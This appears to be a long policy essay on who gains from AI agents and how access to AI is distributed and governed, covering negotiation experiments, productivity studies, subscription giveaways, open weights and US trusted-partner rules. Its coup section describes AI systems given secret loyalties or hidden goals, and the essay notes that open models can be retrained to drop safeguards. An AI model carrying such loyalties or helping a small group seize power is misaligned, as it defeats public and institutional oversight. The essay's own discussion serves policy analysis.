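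The protection isn't complete, since some weak buyers revealed a generous budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the list price. The least reliable model, Qwen2.5-7B, overspent its user's budget in about 12 percent of cases and sold below cost in about 8 percent, while stronger models rarely did either.

Liang and Xu's results suggest that the most capable model does not always win. Capable models were better at finding contracts that produced a large joint profit, and they almost never accepted one that lost money, while the weakest group did so 19 percent of the time. But when the two models came from different companies, capability was a poor predictor of which one got the larger share. Alibaba's best model kept only 27 percent of the joint profit when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google, while Google's best model kept 48 percent as a seller. Project Deal's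 two models came from the same company, so its result may not apply to a choice between companies.

The instructions also mattered a great deal. Liang and Xu told each agent how much each side would lose by delaying. When OpenAI's stronger and weaker models faced each other, buyers got about 67 percent of the profit when they were more patient than the seller and 26 percent when they were less patient. Anyone can tell an agent to be patient, so a user who knows this might get a better deal with a cheap model. Everything Liang and Xu varied explained only about 15 percent of the variation in how agents split the profit. Of that explained portion, they attribute 90 percent to patience and 8 percent to capability.

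Small differences in price can matter to a business with thin margins. Suppose Maria, the hypothetical restaurant owner, keeps $5 of every $100 in sales as profit and spends $30 on ingredients. If her agent pays 2 percent more for ingredients than a competitor's does, she loses 60 cents, or 12 percent of her profit. If it pays 12 percent more, she loses nearly three-quarters of her profit. The 2 percent price gap is probably more realistic for tomatoes, which many suppliers sell at similar prices. The 12 percent gap may be closer for things with no obvious market price, such as a legal settlement.

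### The same assistant in different hands

Even if everyone had the same assistant, some would gain more from it than others, because people differ in what they can do with it. In many experiments, AI has helped the least skilled people most, but in others it has helped people who were already doing well.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a typical office task. Each person answered an email from an imaginary boss by working out what was going wrong in a business and proposing a solution. Without AI, people with more education scored 0.55 standard deviations higher, which put the typical person in that group ahead of roughly 70 percent of the less-educated group. With an assistant based on GPT-4.1, the gap shrank to 0.14 standard deviations.

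Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Less-educated people who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who hadn't, so they hadn't simply handed the work over to it. But more-educated people again did clearly better than less-educated people. They had also used the assistant a little more effectively, for instance by giving it more detailed instructions.

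Cruces and colleagues cite similar results from workplaces. Among 5,172 customer-support workers, an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average, but by 30 percent or more for novices and less-skilled workers. At Boston Consulting Group, AI improved work by about 43 percent for consultants in the lower half and 17 percent for those in the upper half.

The pattern isn't universal, even in similar jobs. In *Generative AI in Action*, a 2026 field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, middling performers had the largest gains in how fast they identified a customer's problem. Cruces and colleagues also cite data on more than 160,000 software developers, in which experienced developers made most of the gains.

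The most worrying result comes from an experiment in Kenya, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. Nicholas Otis and colleagues recruited 640 owners of small businesses such as farms, restaurants and car washes. They gave half of them a business adviser based on GPT-4, available on WhatsApp, and the other half a training guide. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did almost 10 percent worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent.

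Struggling and successful business owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that struggling owners tended to follow generic suggestions to cut prices or advertise more, which raised their costs or reduced what they earned on each sale. Successful owners chose ideas that suited their business. One car-wash owner began selling cold sodas to waiting customers, and a cybercafé owner rented out gaming accessories.

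The results probably differ because the office task in Argentina had a fairly clear answer, which the assistant could write down. Running a shop involves choosing among dozens of plausible ideas, and people who already run one well are better at choosing. If this is right, giving everyone the same assistant could narrow gaps in paperwork and widen them in business.

The Kenyan experiment took place in 2023, and a current assistant might ask to see the accounts before recommending a price cut. Human help might also make a difference. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that some evidence supports combining AI advice with human coaches. Newer trials should help settle this. Cirera et al. (2026), in *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, plan a final survey in 2027, and Anderson et al. (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention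 Tool in Uganda*, are testing an AI mentor with entrepreneurs in Kampala.

### Does an early lead last?

An advantage lasts only if its owner can use it to gain further advantages faster than other people catch up, so a one-time gain of 12 percent does not amount to power.

Rose Hadshar describes how this could happen in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers. Large undertakings have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. If AI can do much of that work, a small group with the best systems could do what used to require a huge staff. Hadshar's most extreme scenario starts with a company whose AI takes over AI research. Each model helps build a better one, and the company gets so far ahead that nobody can catch up.

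Competition among AI companies is the main reason to doubt that a better assistant will turn into wealth and power. If several companies sell models of similar quality, none of them can give its favored users much of a lead, and open-weight models limit how long any lead lasts. Hadshar accepts that strong competition could spread capable AI widely, and that a feedback loop in AI research might be weak. Hadshar also says that an actor that wanted to outgrow everyone else combined would have to start with more than half of world output and stop its technology from spreading. Walmart, which has the largest revenue of any company, takes in the equivalent of about 0.6 percent of world output.

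The evidence on new businesses partly supports the optimists. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025), a study of more than 12.8 million new Chinese firms, finds that more firms started up after the release of ChatGPT, and that small and first-time entrepreneurs accounted for the whole increase. But the increase was concentrated in regions where more people already had AI skills. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) finds that large and small online sellers benefited by similar percentages, which means that large sellers gained more in dollars.

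*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) finds that AI has helped more people start ventures alone, but teams have taken an even larger share of the top places. So AI can make it easier to start a business but no easier to overtake the leaders.

None of this evidence covers a long enough period to show whether people with better agents gain more wealth and power than people with worse ones. Much will depend on whether the same people get every new model first. Suppose a new model gives its users a four-month lead before everyone else catches up, and a better one appears every four months. A company that always got the new model first would always be ahead. If a different company got it first each time, the gains would largely even out. Giving a fixed list of trusted partners early access to every new model is therefore more worrying than restricting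 a single release.

### From wealth to influence over the rules

People who profit from AI can use the money to shape the rules about who gets access to it. Wealthy people have always been able to hire lobbyists, but AI could make lobbying cheaper and more precise. Hadshar imagines a campaign that studies each member of Congress separately and offers money and highly capable AI help with re-election. Nobody yet knows how well this would work, because people may resist persuasion better than the scenario assumes.

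Citizens can use AI too, which matters in Bardhan and Mookherjee's election model because campaign money there wins over voters who don't know what a policy would do for them. In the earlier example, half of all voters were uninformed, and parties gave a rich person three times the weight of a poor person. AI could make campaign spending more persuasive, but it could also explain policies to voters. The table varies both effects in the same example.

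| What AI does | Weight of a rich person relative to a poor one |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 |
| Makes campaign spending twice as persuasive | 4.0 |
| Informs half of the uninformed voters in every class | 1.6 |
| Both | 1.9 |

In this example, better-informed voters more than make up for more persuasive campaigns. The numbers are invented, and the result would be different if mainly rich people used AI to learn about policy, or if the assistants were biased. Hadshar warns that an assistant's advice might subtly favor the company that built it, either because the company trained it to or because nobody checked. Someone who relied on that assistant for political advice would be easier to mislead than someone who knew they were uninformed.

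AI could also help people stand up to companies and officials between elections. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that the wealthy get from lawyers and brokers. An agent could challenge an unfair charge, compare the small print in contracts or find other customers with the same complaint. The rice-card experiment in Indonesia suggests that this could work. A village head there had to offer more rice to a household that knew what it was owed, and the same reasoning implies that making complaints easier would help. An AI assistant could look up the entitlement and write the complaint in a few minutes.

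However, companies can often refuse to deal with a customer's agent. Amazon, WhatsApp and *The New York Times* have terms of service that restrict automated access, and Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over such access. Pattison and colleagues see a legal standard emerging from that case under which an agent would need permission from the platform as well as from its user. Platforms have some good reasons to restrict agents, since automated visitors can overload a website or copy its contents. But if a store can block every agent that compares prices, its customers lose the benefit of having one. Pattison and colleagues want a strong presumption that people may send an agent wherever they are entitled to go themselves.

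### When leaders need fewer people

Voting and complaining work partly because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could end this dependence. If governments and companies earn their money from AI instead of people's work, they will have less reason to pay for schools, hospitals or decent wages.

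Drago and Laine base their model on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with valuable natural resources to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil doesn't need educated taxpayers. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because people still have to get oil out of the ground, while sufficiently advanced AI and robots could do nearly everything. Oil also runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop the rest of the economy.

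Drago and Laine's own evidence shows that the curse isn't inevitable. Citing the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, they compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. From 1995 to 2014, both countries received just over $8,000 in resource income per person, and each was still under the autocrat who had ruled it since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

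Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers' policies depend on what they think threatens their power. A ruler who fears an uprising may spend oil money on clinics to prevent one, even if healthy citizens bring in no revenue. Democracy can have a similar effect. Norway's government gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, but Norwegians can vote it out. The curse should therefore be worst where leaders don't need people's work or their consent.

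The argument also assumes that AI will replace most workers rather than make them more productive, which is still a forecast. Even at Anthropic, where agents work many more hours than people do, employees still have to direct and check them. Drago and Laine acknowledge that regulation, unions and cautious managers could slow the change. They suggest that a sharp rise in corporate taxes as a share of government revenue, coming from AI companies, would be a warning sign that the curse is taking hold. In 2022, that share was 11.5 percent in the average OECD country.

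The landowners of Maharashtra kept poor villagers out of public jobs because they wanted cheap labor. Landowners with robots wouldn't need to do this, but the villagers would also have nothing to bargain with, because the landowners would no longer need their labor.

### Could AI make coups easier?

A government that doesn't need workers may still fear its own soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Hadshar, with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, has examined what could happen if AI takes over military work in *AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power*. 80,000 Hours describes three ways someone could gain control of enough military AI to carry out a coup:

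- A head of state could have the systems trained to obey one person instead of the law.
- Someone at an AI company, or a foreign spy, could give the systems a secret loyalty, which they might pass on to the models they help build.
- A group with much better hacking tools could take over military systems or disable them.

Small forces have seized power before. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. They succeeded because the rest of the army didn't stop them, either because it feared bloodshed or because nobody knew what was happening. Coups almost never occur in mature democracies, where soldiers can expect most of their colleagues to refuse to take part. AI systems loyal to one person would remove that obstacle.

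Very little of this has happened yet. Researchers have trained models to have hidden goals, but the examples so far are simple and easy to detect. Armies also have strong reasons to test a weapon before they trust it, although they might test less carefully in a war or an arms race. And a would-be dictator has to worry that the AI won't stay loyal.

Rivalry among powerful people may be the best protection. Generals, politicians and company owners all stand to lose if one of them takes over, so they have good reasons to stop each other. The Sierra Leonean evidence gives this some support, since people were better off where more families competed to be chief. But the studies of Pakistan's political families suggest that rivalry doesn't always help ordinary people. Rivals also have to notice a threat in time to stop it. In a fictional scenario that Hadshar uses, an AI company gains control of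 a national council because all the members rely on the company's systems for advice. Powerful groups that depend on the same AI supplier may be less independent than they look.

Some people would accept more concentration because it could make AI safer. A single developer wouldn't have to rush to beat competitors, and fewer people would have access to systems that could help make biological weapons. Hadshar replies that the struggle to become that developer could be very dangerous, and that governments have other ways to reduce these risks. One is stronger government oversight, but the powers that stop a company from misusing AI could also make it easier for officials to seize power themselves.

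## Which ways of distributing AI resist capture?

In 2025 and 2026, governments and companies began giving away AI that people would otherwise have to buy. Malta offers residents a free year of ChatGPT Plus, Indian phone companies have bundled AI subscriptions with mobile plans, and South Korea is about to open a free national service. Even when no official picks the recipients, somebody decides how good the AI is, how much of it people get and when the offer ends. The table compares six distribution designs.

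| Design | Who has discretion | What someone could withhold or resell | Who misses out | Closest development evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free basic tier | The company | Better models and longer use; there is little to resell | People without internet access or a well-supported language | Java's roads, where villagers didn't notice missing gravel |
| Subscription or computing allowance for everyone | The government and supplier, when they agree on terms | Quality, usage limits and renewal; people can lend out accounts | People without the right ID, phone plan or spare time | East Java's equal rice shares, which were fair but small |
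| Vouchers for people in need | Whoever sets the formula and approves suppliers | Good value for the voucher; holders may sell it | Eligible people whom the formula misses | Indonesia's food vouchers, which gave poor families fuller portions |
| Licenses from local offices | Local officials | The licenses themselves | People without connections | Thailand's village loans, which favored connected households |
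| Public AI service | The government and its contractors | Quality, speed and links to public services | People who can't use the service or don't trust it | India's national welfare programs, which won votes for the ruling party |
| Open-weight models | The developer before release, cloud companies afterwards | Future versions and computing power, but no model that people have already downloaded | People without computing power or skill | Sierra Leone's chiefs, who did less harm where they had rivals |

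Licenses given out by local offices are probably the easiest to capture, because an official chooses the recipients one by one. Most of the other designs shift discretion to a supplier or a national government. A supplier is less likely than a local official to favor relatives, but it can make the service worse for everyone.

### Why scarce licenses are riskier

In July 2026, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, promoted free AI subscriptions for 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026). Malaysia has several million people in that age group, so most of them will not get a free subscription.

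Suppose a district has 10,000 people, 15 percent of whom are elites, and elites are 8 percentage points more likely than others to get a license. Both percentages are close to those for formal leaders in Indonesia's health insurance program.

| Licenses available | Chance for an elite person | Chance for anyone else | Licenses held by elites | Elite share of licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50% of people) | 56.8% | 48.8% | 852 | 17% |
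| 1,000 (10% of people) | 16.8% | 8.8% | 252 | 25% |

Whether there are 5,000 licenses or 1,000, elites would hold 15 percent of them without favoritism. Favoritism gives them 102 extra licenses in either case, which is 2 percent of the larger supply and 10 percent of the smaller one. It lowers an ordinary person's chance of getting a license by about 2 percent when there are 5,000 and by 12 percent when there are 1,000. If there are enough licenses for everyone, officials don't have to choose who gets one.

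The example assumes that officials favor elites just as strongly however many licenses they have. Scarcity could make officials bolder, since each license is worth more, or more careful, since more disappointed people are watching. Village leaders in Indonesia took no extra share of PKH, the cash program that reached the fewest households, so scarcity may make officials more careful.

A program can limit access without giving anyone much discretion over who gets it if eligibility is easy to check. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Plus for veterans and servicemembers* (2026) reports that more than 20,000 American veterans and people leaving the military claimed a free year of the subscription in the past 12 months. A service record is hard to fake and leaves the company little to judge. Malaysia could similarly hold a public lottery among everyone aged 18 to 30, which would need only a name and a date of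 birth.

Cheap licenses don't always end scarcity, because usage may still cost money. In September 2026, OpenAI agreed to waive its license fee, normally $15 per user per month, for US federal agencies and to extend the offer to state, local and tribal governments. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, agencies will still pay half the usual price for their staff's usage. An agency can give everyone an account but let managers decide who may run an AI agent all day.

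People who don't get a license may still benefit from someone else's. A shopkeeper with a good AI agent could draft letters for the neighbors, perhaps for a fee. Similarly, connected households in Thai villages lent others part of the money they had borrowed. A ban on sharing licenses would prevent profiteering but also stop this informal help.

### A subscription for every resident

Malta gives people who complete a short course a free year of ChatGPT Plus, under a deal that OpenAI (2026) announced in May. They can choose a Microsoft subscription that includes its Copilot assistant instead. The course takes about two hours, is available in Maltese and English, and is open to residents aged 14 and over, according to the Miami Herald.

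The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026) reports that more than 29,000 people started the programme and 15,839 finished it in the first seven weeks. By early November, about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* puts the number of eligible residents at roughly 574,000, so about 6 percent had earned a subscription in under six months. The true rate is a little higher, because the 574,000 seems to include children under 14.

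This is a fast start for a voluntary course, but the people who finish are unlikely to be typical. A cleaner with two jobs has less time for it than a student. MDIA, the state agency that runs the scheme, also requires an active account with Malta's electronic identity system. India's experience with food rations suggests that even a simple identity requirement can keep out some of the people who most need help. Malta could check whether finishers are typical by comparing their ages, incomes and schooling with those of everyone else.

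MDIA also describes the license as personal, non-transferable and revocable. Holders cannot legally sell it, but they have no lasting right to it either, and the free access ends after 12 months.

In October, an opposition member of parliament, Darren Carabott, asked for the Maltese government's agreement with OpenAI. The economy minister, Silvio Schembri, refused to publish it because it contained commercially sensitive information, but offered to show it to Carabott in confidence, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. Outsiders therefore can't tell what Malta paid. At the US price of $20 a month, 32,000 subscriptions would cost about $7.7 million a year, but a government buying in bulk may have paid much less.

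Secrecy about quality may matter more than secrecy about price. Indonesia's rice cards worked because they told households exactly how many kilograms to expect. A Maltese resident who finds ChatGPT slower or more limited next spring won't know whether OpenAI has broken a promise to the government. Malta could publish which models and usage limits it has bought while keeping the price confidential.

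### Free plans from Indian phone companies

In July 2025, the Indian phone company Airtel began offering its 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, an AI search service that normally cost about $200 a year. Its rival Jio offered 18 months of Google's AI Pro plan. In November 2025, OpenAI began offering a free year of ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan than Plus, directly to people in India.

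These schemes can reach far more people than Malaysia's 100,000 licenses, and no official chooses among the applicants. But Jio's terms favored people who already spent more on their phones. Customers had to be at least 18 and have an unlimited 5G plan costing ₹349 or more, according to the Hindi newspaper Pratahkal. This excluded families with cheaper plans or older phones.

The company can also withdraw a benefit quickly. Pratahkal described Jio's offer in late October 2026. Mathrubhumi's *ജിയോ റീചാർജിൽ വൻ മാറ്റം* (2026) reports that by mid-November, Jio had ended it for prepaid customers and replaced it with Canva Pro, a design tool. Mathrubhumi values the lost benefit at ₹35,100. Over 18 months, that is ₹1,950 a month, more than five times the price of the phone plan it came with.

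Other free offers lead to paid subscriptions. ChatGPT Go renews at ₹399 a month, roughly $4, unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026) reports that Perplexity's new downloads in India have fallen sharply since the giveaway, but people are still using the service and its revenue has risen. Some Indians evidently found the service worth paying for after trying it, which is good for them as well as for Perplexity.

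The risk with these promotions is that people come to depend on free access and then lose it. That loss isn't capture, because the companies had never promised permanent access. Sharp and colleagues expect people with fewer alternatives to rely more heavily on AI agents, which would make an interruption worse for them. A prosperous accountant who loses free access can pay ₹1,950 a month or ask a colleague, while a street trader who had been using it to deal with officials may have to manage without help again.

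### Vouchers and a choice of supplier

A voucher lets people leave a supplier that treats them badly. A US proposal in Tech Policy Press for a guaranteed minimum of AI use, called a Token Floor, would have the Treasury negotiate bulk prices with certified companies, and everyone would get a monthly allowance to spend with any of them. A charge on the largest AI companies' revenue or an existing broadband fund could pay for it. The essay recommends this over "Universal Basic Compute", an idea from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that would give each citizen a share of one company's computing power, which a dissatisfied user could not take elsewhere.

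An allowance counted in tokens would be a poor entitlement because a company could honor a promise of a million tokens with its weakest model. At the prices given earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 costs 40 times as much per token read as GPT-5.6 Luna. An allowance in dollars is harder to weaken. With $20 a month, Maria, the hypothetical restaurant owner, could buy about six days of heavy agent work from Luna or a little over an hour from Fable. She might use Luna for menus and save Fable for help with an eviction notice from her landlord.

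Giving even this modest sum to all 340 million Americans would cost about $80 billion a year before any bulk discount. Congress could spend less by giving vouchers only to people in need, but that would bring back the problem of choosing them. Governments usually choose recipients with formulas based on household assets, and Indonesia's electronic food vouchers suggest this can work well.

But poverty is a weaker guide to who needs AI than to who needs rice. Maria owns a business, so she might score too high to qualify. Her need also arose suddenly, when the eviction notice came, and a formula based on an old census would miss it just as it would miss a failed crop. A legal aid office could hold a small reserve of vouchers for such cases. The office would have some discretion over who got them, but keeping the reserve small would limit how many it could give out as favors.

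Certification also gives officials discretion. If they approve only two companies, vouchers offer little choice, and a company with friends in government could try to keep its rivals off the approved list.

### South Korea's free public service

South Korea is paying for an AI service called AI for All. It will open on December 15, and three groups of companies, led by the telecom firms SK Telecom and KT and the messaging company Kakao, are building it, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). It will offer general chatbots and agents that connect to government systems. SK Telecom plans to let people use it by phone call and text message, which should help those who struggle with apps.

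Koreans have good reasons to want an alternative to foreign AI. *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* (Koh, 2026) mentions strict limits on free versions and the power of foreign companies to raise prices or end a service. The government has promised a free service with no usage limits.

The second promise will be hard to keep. Nam (2026) estimates in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* how many people 256 of Nvidia's B200 chips could serve with a medium-sized model. Each chip can generate about 10,000 tokens a second, so if each user receives 50 tokens a second, the chips can serve about 51,000 people at once. If people ask four questions a day, each answer takes 500 tokens and demand peaks at six times the daily average, the chips could serve 18.4 million people a day.

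Under the same assumptions, the same chips could serve only about 37,000 people if each had an AI agent that wrote a million tokens a day. *Government to Invest 250 Billion Won in 'AI for All' Next Year* (Han and Shin, 2026) reports that the government plans to lease about 2,000 of these chips in 2027, which would be enough for roughly 290,000 such agents. The country has 52 million people, and the government wants to start giving every citizen an agent that same year.

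Most people won't want an agent that works all day, and the companies have to add their own computing power. But if demand outgrows supply, a company that can't limit use may make everyone wait, or answer more questions with a smaller model. SK Telecom has one model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and another with only 7 billion. Similarly, poor households in East Java received less rice when villages divided it evenly, though Koreans would find a smaller model harder to notice than a smaller bag of rice.

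The government's descriptions of the service's quality have varied. On December 1, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet that it would be almost 90 percent as good as some foreign companies' paid services, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). The Korea Herald reported the next day that Bae had described it as on a par with global companies' services. Independent testers could settle this after the launch by giving the same tasks to the public service and the foreign ones.

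The government seems more likely to favor certain companies than certain users. The 2027 budget is 250 billion won, including about 170 billion to lease chips and 10 billion for each of the three groups. Han and Shin report that from March, the government will probably give more chips to the groups with the most users and activity. This rule leaves officials less room to reward their friends, but it gives companies a reason to chase heavy users. A student who already uses a foreign chatbot all day would bring a company more chips than a retired farmer who calls once a month, although the farmer gains more from a public service. Companies could also inflate their numbers with fake accounts, much as officials in India listed workers who didn't exist.

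The program is also meant to build up Korean AI. Companies must use Korean models for at least 80 percent of the service, including at least 30 percent from other Korean companies. In *Can AI be a public utility?* (Han, 2026), technology policy expert Pranab Baruah calls the program "essentially an industrial policy". A government may reasonably want both wider access and a domestic industry. But if a foreign model would handle a widow's pension application better, the quota helps Korean companies while giving her a worse service.

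### What universal access leaves unequal

Sharp and colleagues discuss a more ambitious idea, universal basic agency. They use the political philosopher John Rawls's concept of primary goods, things that people need whatever else they want from life, such as income and basic rights. If AI agents become that widely useful, everyone would have a just claim to one. People would have to be able to use their agent, and it would have to be good enough to make a real difference, but some could still have better agents or more of them.

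If everyone is guaranteed an agent, an official can't give one to a friend's family and refuse the neighbors. But some people can still get better agents, or more use of them, than others. Malta's free subscription is the same plan that James O'Malley, a British writer, pays $20 a month for. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) describes using up the plan's allowance so often that ChatGPT is sometimes unavailable for hours or even days. OpenAI offers five times the allowance for $100 a month.

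Someone could reasonably object that societies already accept large differences in who can afford a good lawyer or financial adviser. Sharp and colleagues leave open whether AI agents deserve a stricter standard. One reason they might is that a rich user can add more agents quickly and cheaply.

A guaranteed minimum should help most with tasks such as filling in a benefits claim, and less in contests. A tenant with a decent free AI agent is much better off than one with no help, but may still lose to a landlord whose agents can search every similar case in the state.

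Sharp and colleagues warn that a government that relies on one supplier to provide this minimum could lock people in and weaken the supplier's competitors, which might increase inequality instead of reducing it. After a few years, a public agent might hold a family's tax records, medical appointments and half-finished applications. Leaving it would take so much work that the supplier could let the service get worse without losing many users. If people could apply for benefits only through the agent, whoever controlled it could also cut them off from the state.

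South Korea has reduced this risk by using three groups of companies, though all three depend on the same ministry for chips, and Bae says they are meant to cooperate under one brand rather than compete. Letting people bid to distribute Raskin rice in Indonesia brought small gains, but a voucher would let every household choose its own supplier. Vouchers protect households better if households can take their records to a new supplier.

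### The case for open weights

Open-weight models offer the strongest protection against a supplier that withdraws access. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, but nobody can do that to a model already stored on thousands of computers around the world.

People who run their own model can also be sure that nobody has changed it, because they have its files and can keep running the same version. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) notes that when OpenAI changed how programs connect to its GPT-3.5 models, hundreds of applications faced costly rewrites. Konwinski cites a more troubling case, an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen answers for users who seemed to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected, but users of a closed model may never discover such a change.

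Most people don't have a computer powerful enough to run a large model, but several companies can host the same open-weight model for them and compete on price and speed. If one company raises its price or slows the service down, customers can move to another and keep using the same model. Similar competition seems to have restrained chiefs in Sierra Leone, but it is missing when a closed model is sold only by its developer.

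### The limits and dangers of open weights

A model that is free to download is still more useful to some people than to others. Sharp and colleagues point out that once the files are available, computing power and engineering skill are still scarce, and richer organizations have more of both. A village school may not have anyone who can install an open model, while a bank can adapt one to its own records and run a thousand copies.

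Hosting companies solve part of this problem but can become gatekeepers themselves. According to Brookings, three companies control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing power. Brookings also cites research finding that closed models account for about 80 percent of use and 96 percent of revenue, even though open models are often cheaper and increasingly comparable. It attributes this to the difficulty of switching. Some customers may also prefer the best closed models or find them easier to use.

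A developer can release one model openly and keep its successor closed. People would still have the old model, but it would lose value in contests against newer ones.

The most serious objection to publishing a model's files is that dangerous uses become harder to stop. A company that runs a closed model can watch for attempts to attack a hospital's computers and close the attacker's account, but it can't do either once attackers can run the model on their own machines. People with the files can also train the model to ignore its safeguards. Since Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards, publishing Fable's files would in effect publish Mythos as well.

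Delay can reduce some of this danger by giving defenders time to fix software flaws, which was the reasoning behind the restricted releases of 2026. It works less well for biological weapons, because a software update can't protect people from a new disease. The case for open weights is therefore strong for models that are good at everyday tasks and add little to what attackers can already do, but much weaker for a model that would give a small group a new way to kill many people.

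### A research commons

Konwinski proposes a research commons as a middle position. This shared institution would give scientists from many organizations access to advanced models and enough computing power to use them, with funding from governments, charities and companies. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and rejects "openness at all costs", but argues that private companies shouldn't be the only ones deciding who may work on the best systems.

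Part of the argument is about safety. If AI could cause disasters, more good researchers should be looking for its faults, but many can now do so only by joining one of a few secretive companies. Konwinski compares AI with the early internet, which might have become a closed network owned by telecom companies if its designers hadn't chosen open standards. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because anyone could adopt an internet standard at little cost, whereas each researcher who uses an advanced model takes up computing power that someone else could have used.

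A commons would therefore have to ration access, and Konwinski doesn't explain who would decide. A committee of eminent professors might favor their former students and the universities they know, much as Thailand's village committees favored their own connections. Konwinski concedes that the commons would have less money than the largest companies, so competition for its computing power could be intense.

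Published criteria would help, and so would a lottery among all proposals that pass a basic quality and safety check. In the lottery, a small university in Kenya would have the same chance as Stanford.

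## Which rules can hold the gatekeepers of AI to account?

A village head in Indonesia had a district government above him, and above that a central government that wanted the rice to reach poor households. The US government and the largest AI companies have no comparable authority above them. They will keep restricting some models as long as a general release would be dangerous, so courts, legislatures, customers and the companies' own staff have to check how they use that power, which requires knowing who got access and why.

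### How the US government selects trusted partners

Anthropic chose its first Project Glasswing partners itself. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* points out that President Trump's June executive order involves the government in such choices.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, has the director of the National Security Agency, which runs US electronic spying, decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then let the government use the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. Companies take part voluntarily, and the order expressly creates no mandatory license.

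The order states that the purpose of early access is to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". Another clause directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Outsiders can judge the choice of partners against these aims. If most partners were large companies with good lobbyists and hardly any were community banks, that would be a reason to look for capture. But "secure innovation" is vague enough to justify choosing almost any company.

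Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, a legal analysis, points out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long early access lasts, so the government and a developer could keep a model among their chosen partners indefinitely. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a water company that officials turned down couldn't use it to sue.

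According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), it is unclear what would happen if the 30 days ran out before officials and a developer agreed. Nominally, the developer could release the model anyway, but few companies would want to try after seeing the government force Anthropic to shut down two models in June.

Officials finished the detailed framework around the start of August. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the White House doesn't plan to publish it and that it doesn't apply to open models once developers have released them. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents in September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the administration hasn't disclosed the framework's contents, its legal basis or which companies are taking part.

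Protect Democracy's request included the documents that identify the trusted partners. At the end of October, the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The framework is seven pages long. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides had reached an agreement in September, after the lawsuit.

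Companies therefore want a status they don't know how to earn. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that this status may be among the most sought-after in corporate America. Just Security notes that the law firm A&O Shearman urged companies to approach the relevant agencies early. WSGR Data Advisor's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* warns that partners may have to disclose sensitive information and agree to keep collaborating with the government. This is sensible advice for clients, but a rural hospital is unlikely to have a Washington law firm to provide it.

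The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical case in which officials give the Republican National Committee early access before an election, refuse it to the Democrats and tell nobody. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public might never find out if it did.

Critics on the right have similar worries. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that later administrations will use any regulatory choke point as a political tool. It prefers the voluntary testing that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has done since 2024. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements behind that testing didn't let the public see the tests and didn't cover every leading company.

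### Unreleased models and favored customers

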